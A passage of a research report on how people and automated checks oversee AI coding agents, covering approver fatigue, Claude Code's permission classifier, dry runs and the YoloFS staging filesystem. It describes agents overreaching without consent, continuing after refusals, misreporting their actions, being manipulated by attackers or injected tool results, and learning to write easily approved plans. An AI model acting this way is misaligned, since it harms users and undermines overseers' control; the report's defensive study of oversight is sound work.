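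The researchers also surveyed 308 Android users and found that even people who read permissions often misunderstood them. Respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow, and just 8 of 302 got all three right. Those who said they had looked at permissions during their last installation answered 30% of the questions correctly, compared with 19% for the rest. One permission allowed an app to place phone calls, but its large heading, "Services that cost you money", misled people who read it. Almost as many thought that it let the app charge their credit card (27) as knew that it let the app make calls (30).

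The results for browsers a year later were more encouraging. Akhawe and Felt measured how often people ignored a warning and continued, across more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary browsing.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site distributes malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site tries to steal passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Site's security certificate is invalid | 33.0% | 70.2% |

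Warnings about malicious software and phishing are almost always correct, so the first two rows are close to true unsafe approval rates. Those rates are far below the 86% in Anthropic's experiment, likely because these warnings take over the whole page, advise against continuing, and are rare for most people. By contrast, an agent's approval request usually looks the same whether the command is harmless or disastrous, and it may appear dozens of times in a session.

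Certificate warnings differ because a badly configured but harmless site can trigger them, so some of the people who continued had correctly judged that nothing was wrong. Like the 97% for Claude Code, the click-through rate includes both sensible and careless decisions.

The large gap between the two browsers suggests that a warning's design matters, but design doesn't explain all of it. Chrome didn't let users bypass certificate errors on some important sites, where they might have been most cautious, and Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so a person who visited the same faulty site nine times was counted once in Firefox and nine times in Chrome. The number of clicks needed to continue doesn't seem to have caused the gap. Firefox required three clicks for certificate warnings and Chrome required one, but Chrome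 required more clicks than Firefox for malicious software warnings, and people still ignored Chrome's more often.

Stronger evidence came later from a field test in Chrome, where a redesigned certificate warning raised the share of people who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released the new design, the share rose from 37% to 62%. The earlier figures therefore depended partly on the warning's design, not just on people's inattention.

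In the browser data, 34.8% of Firefox users on Linux ignored phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% of those on Windows, although Linux gives no protection against phishing. People who ran experimental versions of the browsers also ignored several kinds of warning more often. Perhaps technically skilled people are more willing to take a risk, or more confident that they can recognize a false alarm. An organization's best engineers may therefore not be its most careful approvers.

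### When people review an agent's work

Recent studies of agents suggest that the habit extends beyond approval requests. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they stayed busy in a session but judged only whether the final result worked. One said they looked at little of a coding agent's work "unless it is not working". Some had decided not to check low-stakes work, which is often reasonable. Others realized only later that they had stopped checking, for example when a cited article turned out not to exist.

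The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew some Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a "silent" error that the tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which results were available. In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the required tests, so the problem was what they checked rather than a lack of effort. In 23 cases they did a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested something related to the task's requirements, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the error. Participants still overlooked the evidence in 5 of those 35 cases, and recognized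 the error but failed to fix it in 4 more.

Most participants who left an error unfixed didn't realize it, and in 34 of the 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Similarly, Yan found that people supervising the simulated assistant reported a strong sense of control under all three permission systems, although the systems differed in how much unwanted action got through. Asking approvers whether they feel in control or review carefully is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they let through.

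Seeing a failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the pattern is plausible but needs a larger study. After participants saw how they had done on the first three tasks, the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although some of that increase may be due to practice.

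Reviewing code for several minutes differs from answering a request in a few seconds, and these errors took some work to find. The experiment is therefore more informative about the failure in which the screen doesn't show the problem. It suggests that approvers who are told to investigate for themselves will often do so without asking the right question.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a related risk, that an attacker could turn an agent against its user. They gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email, with secretly manipulated agents. Few noticed anything wrong. More noticed when an alert interrupted their work than when a notice appeared only at the start, and technical experts did no better than others. The group sizes in the paper's text and tables don't match, so its exact percentages are best left out, but the general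 finding agrees with the browser research.

None of these studies followed people for months, but Mitchell and colleagues expect the problem to grow with long use. They argue that, as with earlier kinds of automation, the more an agent does by itself, the less practice and awareness its human operator has when it needs help. If they are right, a drop from 17% to 5% during one session would be only the short-term part of the decline. Their position paper relies on other people's research, much of it about other kinds of automation, so their claim about approvers is still a prediction.

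### Measuring an organization's own approvers

Published rates come from other people's tools, tasks and definitions of harm, so an organization that relies on approval needs to measure its own. The basic method, used in Anthropic's experiment, is to occasionally replace the text of a request with harmful text, make sure that approving it runs nothing, and record the reviewer's answer. The weaknesses of existing studies suggest some improvements to this method.

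Planted harmful requests should be rare. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were harmful, and in Yan's, 7 of 18 were. People who keep seeing harmful requests have reason to look harder than they would at work, where there may be one in thousands. Each planted request should appear at a random moment, so that differences between fast and slow workers can't explain a decline over the session. It also helps to plant harmless requests that look alarming, such as deleting a folder that the user has just asked the agent to delete. If approvers start refusing those as well, they have become more suspicious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

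Using more planted requests makes the measured unsafe approval rate more precise. With 100, each answered by a different person, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points either way. Detecting a fall in the rate from 20% to 10% after a change to the screen would take roughly 200 planted requests before the change and 200 after it. Several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because a careless approver tends to be careless repeatedly.

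People may approve an unsafe action because the screen doesn't show its consequence or because they overlook it, and the unsafe approval rate counts both. To tell them apart, a tester can show the same requests to a second group, give them plenty of time, tell them to read everything, and ask what each action would do. If they can't say, the screen doesn't show the consequence, and the first group's approvals aren't evidence of inattention. If they can say, but people at work still approve the action, those people either didn't read the request or didn't mind the consequence, and a short interview soon afterwards may settle which. Hossain and colleagues' participants answered only 57% of comprehension questions correctly when using the conventional screen, which suggests that it lacked much of the information they needed.

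Response times are easy to log but hard to interpret. Yan's participants spent an average of about 8 seconds on each action, which is enough to read one plain sentence but far too little to open a script. A very short time shows that the approver can't have read a long command. A longer time may mean that the approver was thinking carefully or had stepped away.

Finally, a refusal counts as a success only if it prevents the effect. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Testers can let the agent continue after a refusal in a disposable copy of the system, then check the final state for the harm that the approver tried to stop.

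## Deciding which actions go to a person

Approvers miss more problems as requests accumulate, so each request about a harmless action makes it slightly more likely that they will approve a harmful one later. Whoever sets up an agent therefore has to decide when it should ask for approval. It can ask before every action, only before actions with certain effects, once about a plan, or at intervals during the work. An automated check can also decide most cases and leave the rest to a person.

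### Asking before every action

Wang and colleagues found this rule in the restricted mode of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and in what was then Claude Code's default mode. Its one real advantage is that a person has a chance to stop every action, even if nobody has labeled the tools correctly. That suits a short job on a sensitive system, where someone can give each request proper attention. On a long job, it produces the stream of routine requests that people stop reading.

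### Asking by effect

A harness can instead request approval only when an action is hard to undo or reaches beyond the user's own work. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such a rule in a computing environment for scientists. By default, the environment's coding agents can edit files in the user's project and data folders freely but need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, partly because an agent that edited its own configuration could change which actions require approval. Submitting a workflow always requires approval, even if the user has turned off requests for routine shell commands.

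The instructions in *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of when background agents should stop, are broader. Under them, the model should involve a person when an action is external, destructive, sensitive, costly or hard to reverse, or when the evidence for it is weak or conflicting. Reaching a point of commitment is not by itself a reason to involve a person.

Some systems let the agent decide when to ask, for example when its confidence falls below a threshold. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives reasons to be wary of this. Ten models read short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The models then had to carry out some of the same tasks with tools. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging, and one model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear because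 the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the second never mentioned permission.

In paired scenarios, making an action irreversible reduced how often the models went ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Making the result visible to other people usually made little difference. Each comparison covers only a few kinds of situation, but the second suggests that a rule should mention recipients explicitly.

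The three models Pochampally tested made the right choice in 97% to 100% of cases when given a written rule, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. This supports the earlier suggestion that effect labels need an accompanying instruction. But the test cases stated the relevant facts, and a model can't follow "ask before anything irreversible" if the tool's description doesn't reveal that the action is irreversible.

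People disagree about when an agent should ask, so someone also has to choose the rule. Three computer-science students who labeled the scenarios agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act (a chance-corrected score of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The main weakness of requesting approval based on a tool's labeled effects is that a tool mislabeled as harmless triggers no request, so the approver has no chance to catch the error. A cautious harness can ask about every unlabeled tool, but roughly half of the tools from an unfamiliar publisher have no labels, so this brings back many of the requests the rule was supposed to remove.

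### Approving a plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and explores, then proposes a plan. In most sessions it can't edit anything until the user approves the plan, which the user can rewrite first. Users reject plans far more often than single commands. A misunderstanding is easy to correct before the work has begun.

However, the agent writes the plan before it has discovered many important facts. A reasonable plan might include the line "Run the setup script" without identifying the database that the script will empty. An agent may also depart from its plan. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents, and the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it performed. One agent reported choosing July 4 as a travel date when the screen showed July 9.

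Approving a plan is a good way to settle the direction of the work. That approval can also cover a destructive step if the plan names both the step and its target. Otherwise, the agent should ask again when it reaches that step.

### Checking at intervals

Seven of those eight people disliked checking an agent's work only at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Zhou and colleagues built a model to find the best points in between for the user to check. For each step, it uses the probability that the agent gets the step right and four durations: how long the user takes to confirm the work so far, to inspect one step when looking for an error, and to explain a correction, and how long the agent takes to redo the step.

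Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* · *V*(*j*) + Σ *q*ₘ [*d*ₘ + *x*ₘ + *r*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1)].

Here *c* is the time the check takes, *P* is the probability that every step since *i* is right, and *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *j*. The sum covers the cases in which something went wrong, and *q*ₘ is the probability that the first error was at step *m*. The user spends *d*ₘ going through the steps to find the error and *x*ₘ explaining the correction, and the agent spends *r*ₘ redoing steps *m* to *j*. The calculation then continues from the last correct step, *m* − 1. A program works backward from the end of the task and, for each starting point, picks the next check that minimizes the total expected time.

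The model assumes that an uncorrected error spoils everything after it, so small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without error only 35% of the time. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the model places a check after nearly every step if each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, but only one check, at the end, if each succeeds 99% of the time.

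To test the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks at times set by the model and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. They shortened the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single final check.

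These results are about time, and the model assumes that the agent can redo any wrong step, so it treats a mistaken payment as fixable, like a badly cropped photo. It also assumes that users notice every error when they check, and participants had good reason to look, because six of their seven trials contained an error. As agents become more reliable, the model's output approaches a single check at the end, which is efficient for editing photos but too late to stop an agent from deleting a database. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors other than time and requiring checks before high-stakes actions, but leave both to future work.

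### When more requests catch fewer harms

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes a different assumption, that each request makes the reviewer less reliable. After ℓ requests, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. The rate then drops by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

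A language model scored 125 actions for risk, and Turan varied the minimum score at which an action went to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan calls this a modeling result and states that no human reviewers took part. The fatigue curve is an assumption, and the labels are one person's judgments. The best shares in the table are a poor guide to ordinary work, because two-thirds of the actions in the set count as dangerous. Some of these, such as discarding unpushed work, are actions that an attentive reviewer might rightly allow. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is still the best evidence that approvers tire.

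A tired reviewer who catches only one dangerous action in five will still catch more if shown more of them, so fatigue alone doesn't make additional requests harmful. Sending fewer requests helps only if the ones left out are mostly harmless, so that the dangerous ones reach a less tired reviewer.

### A day of 400 actions

As an illustration, suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, two of which are harmful and equally likely to come at any point. The approver refuses 60% of the harmful actions among the day's first 50 requests and 20% of those that come later. Under one rule, the approver reviews every action. Under another, the approver reviews only the 40 actions a day whose declared effects are destructive or external. Because some labels are wrong, those 40 include only three-quarters of the harmful actions. Over 100 days, the agent attempts 200 harmful actions.

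| | Ask about every action | Ask by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 400 | 40 |
| Harmful actions refused | 50 | 90 |
| Harmful actions shown but approved | 150 | 60 |
| Harmful actions never shown | 0 | 50 |

Under the first rule, an eighth of the harmful actions arrive among the first 50 requests, so the approver refuses 25% of them on average (⅛ × 60% + ⅞ × 20%). Under the second, every request arrives while the approver is still fresh, so that rule stops more harm even though the approver never sees a quarter of the harmful actions. At the average of 8 seconds per request for Yan's participants, reviewing also takes about 5 minutes a day instead of 53.

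The advantage depends on choosing the right 40 actions. Asking by effect keeps this advantage only while it picks out more than 42% of the harmful ones, and choosing the 40 at random would stop only 12 of the 200. If the approver never tired, asking about everything would be better, stopping 120.

If approvers refused requests at rates like those of Anthropic's testers (17% for the first 50 requests and 5% after that), asking them about every action would stop 13 of the 200 harmful ones. Choosing which actions to ask about by their effect would double that to about 26, but most of the harmful actions would still go ahead.

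### What Claude Code's automated check is told

According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder. Nearly everything else goes to an automated check, a second language model that can block a tool call before it runs.

The check receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, including the short description that a human approver sees next to a command, so that the agent can't use them to cause a bad decision. Anthropic also removes tool results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

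The check is instructed to judge a command by its real-world impact instead of its wording. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check evaluates what the script does, using the script's text from an earlier tool call. If the script came with a downloaded project, like `setup.py` in the first example, the check's input includes the command but not the code. A default rule against running code from outside repositories might still block the command, but only because the source is unfamiliar.

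Later versions fill some of these gaps by looking up the missing fact or requiring the agent to state it:

- Before a git push or a pull request, the check learns whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The same push can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.
- Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and tells the check whether there is any such work to lose.
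- If a command would delete a whole folder but identifies it only by a variable whose value the check can't see, the check blocks it. The agent can try again with the actual path written out.

Some evidence suggests that these facts help. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, ran the check on synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by adding context of this kind. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. In Anthropic's own earlier tests, however, the check got worse at recognizing overreach when it also received all the agent's messages and tool results. The check, like a human approver, seems to do better with a few relevant facts than with a full record.

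### Seeing the danger but misjudging consent

The check missed 17% of real overreaching actions, but this figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check misjudged whether the user had consented to the action, rather than how dangerous it was. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, but hadn't mentioned a force-push (a command that overwrites the history of a shared repository). In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

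To avoid these errors, the check needed information about what the user had agreed to, which the user could have supplied immediately. More information about effects would not have helped. This suggests that software should work out what a command will do and ask the person when the effect is serious and consent is unclear.

Anthropic's figures give an idea of how many requests that might mean. The check's quick first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and flagged 8.5% of routine ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If a person reviewed the actions that the second stage clears, the 400-action day would produce about 32 requests, and roughly one in ten of all the harmful actions would be among those reviewed. Nobody has reported testing this arrangement.

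Under Claude Code's current rules for consent, a user's message normally has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, to clear a block. "You can force-push" is not enough, and an approval covers one action unless the user says otherwise. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, regardless of how much is at stake. Users who want to decide on particular commands themselves, such as every production deployment, have to write a rule. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

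### Predicting the user's answer

Software could also learn what a particular user tends to allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to decide whether an imagined assistant could share their personal data, such as a calendar entry or a passport number, with various tools. The researchers then combined a language model that read a person's earlier answers with a method that finds people who answer similarly.

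The combined system predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. On the quarter of requests where it was most confident, it got 94.4% right, so a cautious version would decide only those and leave the rest to the user. With no earlier answers from the user, it got 66.9% right, slightly worse than always predicting "yes" (69%). A few earlier answers raised this to 77.7%.

The errors matter more than the average would lead a reader to think. In 15.2% of the cases where people had said they would never share an item, the system predicted that they would. It got only 59% of decisions about payment details right, mostly because it refused when the user would have agreed. The test also left out every answer of the form "yes, but ask me next time", and those are probably the decisions people most want to make themselves.

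Even a perfect prediction of the user's answer could reproduce a poor decision. Participants often shared data that the task didn't need, including 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it. A system trained on such answers would repeat the mistake without showing anyone a request. The study also covered only data sharing in imagined scenarios, and someone's willingness to share a calendar is weak evidence of whether they would let an agent delete it.

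### Redesigning agents so that people can oversee them

All these approaches treat an approver's attention as limited and try to use it carefully. Mitchell and colleagues object that the way companies build and use agents wears down that attention, and they want developers and employers to redesign both the agents and the work to suit the people who oversee them.

Some proposals reduce the number of approval requests. Developers can set firm limits on what an agent does alone, or let it finish a unit of work so a person can review the related changes together. Other proposals deliberately slow the approver down. Before a consequential step, the interface could offer several options instead of one recommendation, or ask the approver what assumption the approval rests on. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and choose reviewers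 who don't benefit from approving.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that automation reduces operators' practice and awareness. This argument also counts against automated checks, which leave people only the rare and difficult cases. They warn that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when training agents, which could teach agents to write plans that are easy to approve without careful review. They agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that no interface can fully make up for a long session or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.

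They have not tested these proposals together on people who approve agents' actions. Rotation and separate reviewers suit a company better than a developer working alone. Nobody can examine their assumptions 400 times a day, so this approach also needs a good rule for choosing which actions to ask about.

But Anthropic's experiment with paid testers doesn't refute their position either. The testers used an ordinary approval screen during a long run of routine requests, the arrangement that Mitchell and colleagues want to replace. A fairer test would compare the automated check with people who receive only a few requests a day, each with a clear statement of what the action will do.

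## Previewing effects: dry runs, predictions and staged changes

Software must work out an action's effects before an approval request can describe them clearly. A *preview* is a description of those effects, produced before they become final. Unlike an effect declaration, a preview describes one particular call, so a preview of `rm *.log` can list each file that the command will delete.

A preview can come from the service that will make the change, from a language model that predicts it, or from a trial run on a separate copy. Services and trial runs give much more reliable previews than models do, but they also miss some effects.

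### Dry runs

In a *dry run*, the service itself works out the changes without making them. Terraform, a tool for creating and changing servers, databases and other cloud infrastructure, relies heavily on dry runs. An engineer or an agent describes the desired infrastructure in configuration files. HashiCorp, which develops Terraform, explains in *terraform plan command* that the command reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the configuration, and lists the changes that would make the two match.

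HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* includes an example of an effect that the request alone would not reveal. A user replaces one secret value in the configuration. This looks like a small update, but Terraform can't change that value in place, so the plan shows that it will destroy the object and create a new one. The plan ends with the line "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". The object in the tutorial is only a randomly generated name. Replacing a database, however, could erase its contents, and an approver who saw only the edited line would have no reason to expect that.

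Terraform can also produce the plan in a machine-readable form, where this change appears as the actions "delete" and "create". A harness could let plans without deletions through and send the others to a person. It would then decide when to ask based on the change itself instead of a label that someone wrote in advance.

A Terraform plan leaves some things out. Values that don't exist yet, such as the address of a new server, appear as "known after apply". The plan lists infrastructure but not the data stored on it, so an approver can see that a database will be deleted but not how many customers' records it holds. The `-refresh=false` option makes Terraform ignore changes made outside it, and HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. The `-target` option limits the plan to the chosen objects and the ones they depend on. If an agent chooses the options, the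 harness should either forbid these two or make sure the approver knows when they are used.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of machines, can dry-run individual requests. If a request includes the parameter `dryRun=All`, the server carries out every normal step except storing the result. It checks permissions, fills in default values, runs any checks the organization has added, and returns the object it would have stored. The added checks can change or reject a request, so the returned object may differ from what the agent wrote.

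Some of the checks are separate programs that could have side effects. Kubernetes rejects a dry run that would trigger such a program unless its developer has declared it safe for dry runs. The guarantee that a dry run changes nothing therefore depends partly on these declarations being correct, which is also a weakness of MCP's annotations.

A dry run in Kubernetes requires the same permission as the real change. An agent can't hold a credential that allows only previews, so the harness has to prevent the agent from sending the real request. The harness should also check the exact parameter, because the documentation lists `?dryRun` without a value as allowing side effects.

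The Kubernetes preview is least informative about deletions. After a real deletion request, other programs may start cleaning up at any time and in any order, but a dry run stops before any cleanup begins. A dry run also stores nothing, so each preview in a series starts from the present state rather than the state the earlier steps would leave. Each preview can therefore look harmless even if the steps would cause harm in combination.

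A database *transaction* is a group of commands that takes effect as a whole when someone commits it. If someone rolls it back instead, the data stays as it was. The `EXPLAIN` command in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, estimates how many rows another command involves, but these estimates are rarely exact. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` reports the true numbers, but like `prisma migrate diff`, it is less harmless than it sounds, because it runs the command to get them. To preview a command that changes data, the documentation suggests using `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` inside a transaction and then rolling back. An agent that forgets the transaction will make the change it wanted to preview.

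Rolling back a preview restores the rows but doesn't undo other side effects. If the database sends an email whenever someone deletes a customer, the preview may send it too. According to PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation*, the counters that number new records don't go back either. Some checks run only at commit, so a preview that never commits can't show that they would have failed.

### A deletion meant for 12 records

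Suppose an employee loads 12 test customers into a company's database with its import tool, and later asks an agent to delete them. The agent writes:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE source = 'import';`

Two years earlier, the company had used the same tool to import 48,198 real customers from an older system, so the command matches 48,210 records. The command's wording doesn't show this, so even an approver who knows the database language well could approve it.

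A harness with previews could handle the request as follows.

1. It requires the agent to state how many records it expects to delete. The agent answers 12.
2. It opens a transaction and runs the deletion. The database replies `DELETE 48210`, in the format that Postgres Pro's *Read Committed isolation level* shows for a single row.
3. It rolls the transaction back, which restores all the customers.
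4. It compares 48,210 with 12 and reports the mismatch to the agent, without involving a person.
5. The agent looks at the records, finds that the test customers all have email addresses ending in `test.example`, and adds that condition. The new preview matches 12 records.
6. The harness shows the approver those 12 customers and asks whether to delete them.

Comparing the two numbers doesn't require the approver's attention, but it can't catch a command that deletes the wrong 12 records. For that, the approver needs to see which customers they are. `DELETE 12` also counts only rows in the table named in the command. If the database automatically deletes each customer's orders as well, the harness has to count those separately.

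Counting the matching records before deleting them can give a different number from the number actually deleted. Under PostgreSQL's default settings, two commands in one transaction can see different data if another user commits a change in between. The number that the deletion itself returns is more reliable.

### Predictions by a model

Many tools have no dry run, but a language model can predict what a call to them would do. ToolEmu, a test system from 2023, used a model to simulate tools so that researchers could see how an agent would behave with, for example, a bank account without connecting a real one. Previewing a call is much harder because the prediction has to be right about one actual system, while ToolEmu's simulated results only had to be plausible.

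*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports how often a model correctly predicted its environment's responses during tasks in a command-line terminal. When the model made an explicit prediction, it was right 69.9% of the time before being trained to predict these responses and 78.3% after. In a task involving the mail server Postfix, the trained model correctly predicted that a planned change would fail, because Postfix rejects unknown recipients before it works out where to route their mail. Before the training, the model had the order backwards and kept trying unsuccessful fixes until time ran out.

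This accuracy can help an agent choose what to try next, but more than one in five of the previews shown to an approver would be wrong. If the errors were independent, ten predictions in a row would all be correct only about 9% of the time.

The average can also hide the most important errors. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tested predictions in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science tasks. A predictor that kept training alongside the agent got 84–86% of the results exactly right. It identified 99% of the commands that the simulator would reject, but only 73–75% of the steps that would end the session. Ending a simulation resembles deleting a database only in that both are uncommon and the agent can't reverse them, but a predictor that has mostly seen ordinary steps may do worst on such outcomes. The accuracy of another predictor, which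 the researchers stopped training at the start, fell from 81% to 68% as its agent kept learning. A predictor for real tools could become outdated in the same way whenever a service changed.

An exact match is a stricter standard than an approver needs. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model judges whether a prediction captures what the action does to the world, regardless of wording. This test fits the purpose of a preview better, though the judge can make mistakes too.

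Agents don't necessarily benefit from having a predictor. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), most models rarely chose to consult one. In agent tasks, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average when they had access to one. Developers who want predictions would probably need the harness, rather than the model, to request them.

Even a much better predictor would need to know about the workspace as well as the command, since `make clean` was harmless in one of the two workspaces described earlier and deleted the source code in the other. Predictions therefore make more sense as warnings than as reassurance. If a model predicts that a command will empty a table, the harness can stop and investigate, but it should still run its usual checks when the model predicts no harm.

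### Running the action on a staged copy

With *staging*, the command really runs, but its changes stay in a separate copy until someone commits or discards them. Programmers already get some of this protection from git, which records versions of a project's files. But git doesn't cover files outside the project or files it has been set to ignore, which are often the most sensitive. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

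Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of file accidents, built a more complete system called YoloFS and presented it in 2026 at SOSP, a leading operating systems conference. YoloFS is a Linux filesystem that sits between an agent's commands and the computer's real files. It works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini.

Suppose an agent working in YoloFS runs a script that edits a settings file, deletes some notes and renames a large video. The script's later commands find the new settings and the renamed video but not the notes, even though the original files haven't changed. YoloFS stores the edited settings separately and keeps a table that maps each path to a staged file, an original file or nothing. The video's new name points to the original, so YoloFS doesn't have to copy it. A journal records every change in order.

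At the end of the session, the user can see the net result, which here is one file modified, one deleted and one renamed. The user can then commit the changes, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files that command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot, and YoloFS uses the journal to rebuild the table as it was then. YoloFS keeps the abandoned steps, so the user can still find out what went wrong, and the agent can go forward again if returning was a mistake.

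Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS controls access to files before a command reads them. The user can give each path one of five policies: allow everything, ask first, allow reading but ask before writing, allow reading only, or deny everything. A folder's policy applies to its contents unless a more specific rule overrides it. When a command needs the user's approval to access a path, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access.

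The user can make an answer permanent, and it then applies to that path no matter which command reaches it. This is safer than saving an approval for a command such as `python3 setup.py`, whose effect can change. It is also easier to reuse, because a long chain of commands like the one Codex wrote to replace a single word will never recur in the same form. A rule that matches the command is therefore either useless or far too broad.

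Zhong and colleagues illustrate the whole design with a software package whose build script secretly tries to read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other machines. An ordinary approval request would show only `cargo build`, a routine command. YoloFS lets the command start without approval, but when the script tries to read the key, it shows the user a request that names the key, which the user can refuse. Any changes the script makes to other files stay in the staged copy. The agent then sees the refused access and the changes, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different package.

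### Eleven tasks with hidden damage

To test whether an agent would use this information, the researchers created 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a linter, which should only check code for mistakes, deleted source files. The researchers varied how hard it was to foresee the damage by reading the code. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did not tell it to look for destructive changes.

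| Where the damage was hidden | Tasks | Agent undid it | Agent accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one readable script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| In a script called by a build file | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Behind three or more layers of files | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| In a compiled program without source code | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. It accepted the changes in the remaining 3, but they were still in the staged copy, where a user could reject them. Hiding the harmful code deeper made no clear difference, probably because the agent could judge the changed files without understanding the code.

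In the three tasks it got wrong, Claude saw the changes and considered them normal. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. Claude noted the deletion but took it for ordinary deployment behavior. An installation script overwrote the project's settings with production defaults, which Claude called "safe and expected". A tool for fixing configuration files changed two of them, and Claude read both files and concluded that the changes were the expected fixes.

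Anyone can tell that a linter shouldn't delete files, but a tool for fixing settings has to change settings, so only someone who knows what the settings should be can recognize a wrong change. More detail about the effects would hardly have helped in these three cases because, as with Claude Code's automated check, the missing information was what the user wanted.

The eight successes contrast with Kovalenko and Redchych's results, in which effect labels made no measurable difference. Unlike a label, YoloFS showed the model exactly which files had changed and let it restore them. The experiment didn't test the list of changes and the ability to restore files separately, so the list alone might have been much less effective.

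The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code each, so a missing file was easy to notice. A real build can change thousands of files, which would make one wrong deletion much harder for agents and people to spot. No human users took part, so whether they would have rejected the three remaining changes is unknown.

### How often YoloFS interrupts the user

The researchers also tested 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, moving or deleting a file. A program stood in for the user, allowing every request and choosing "don't ask again" where it could. The first four rows give the average number of requests per task.

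| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Files outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Files reached through a link | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| All tasks | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
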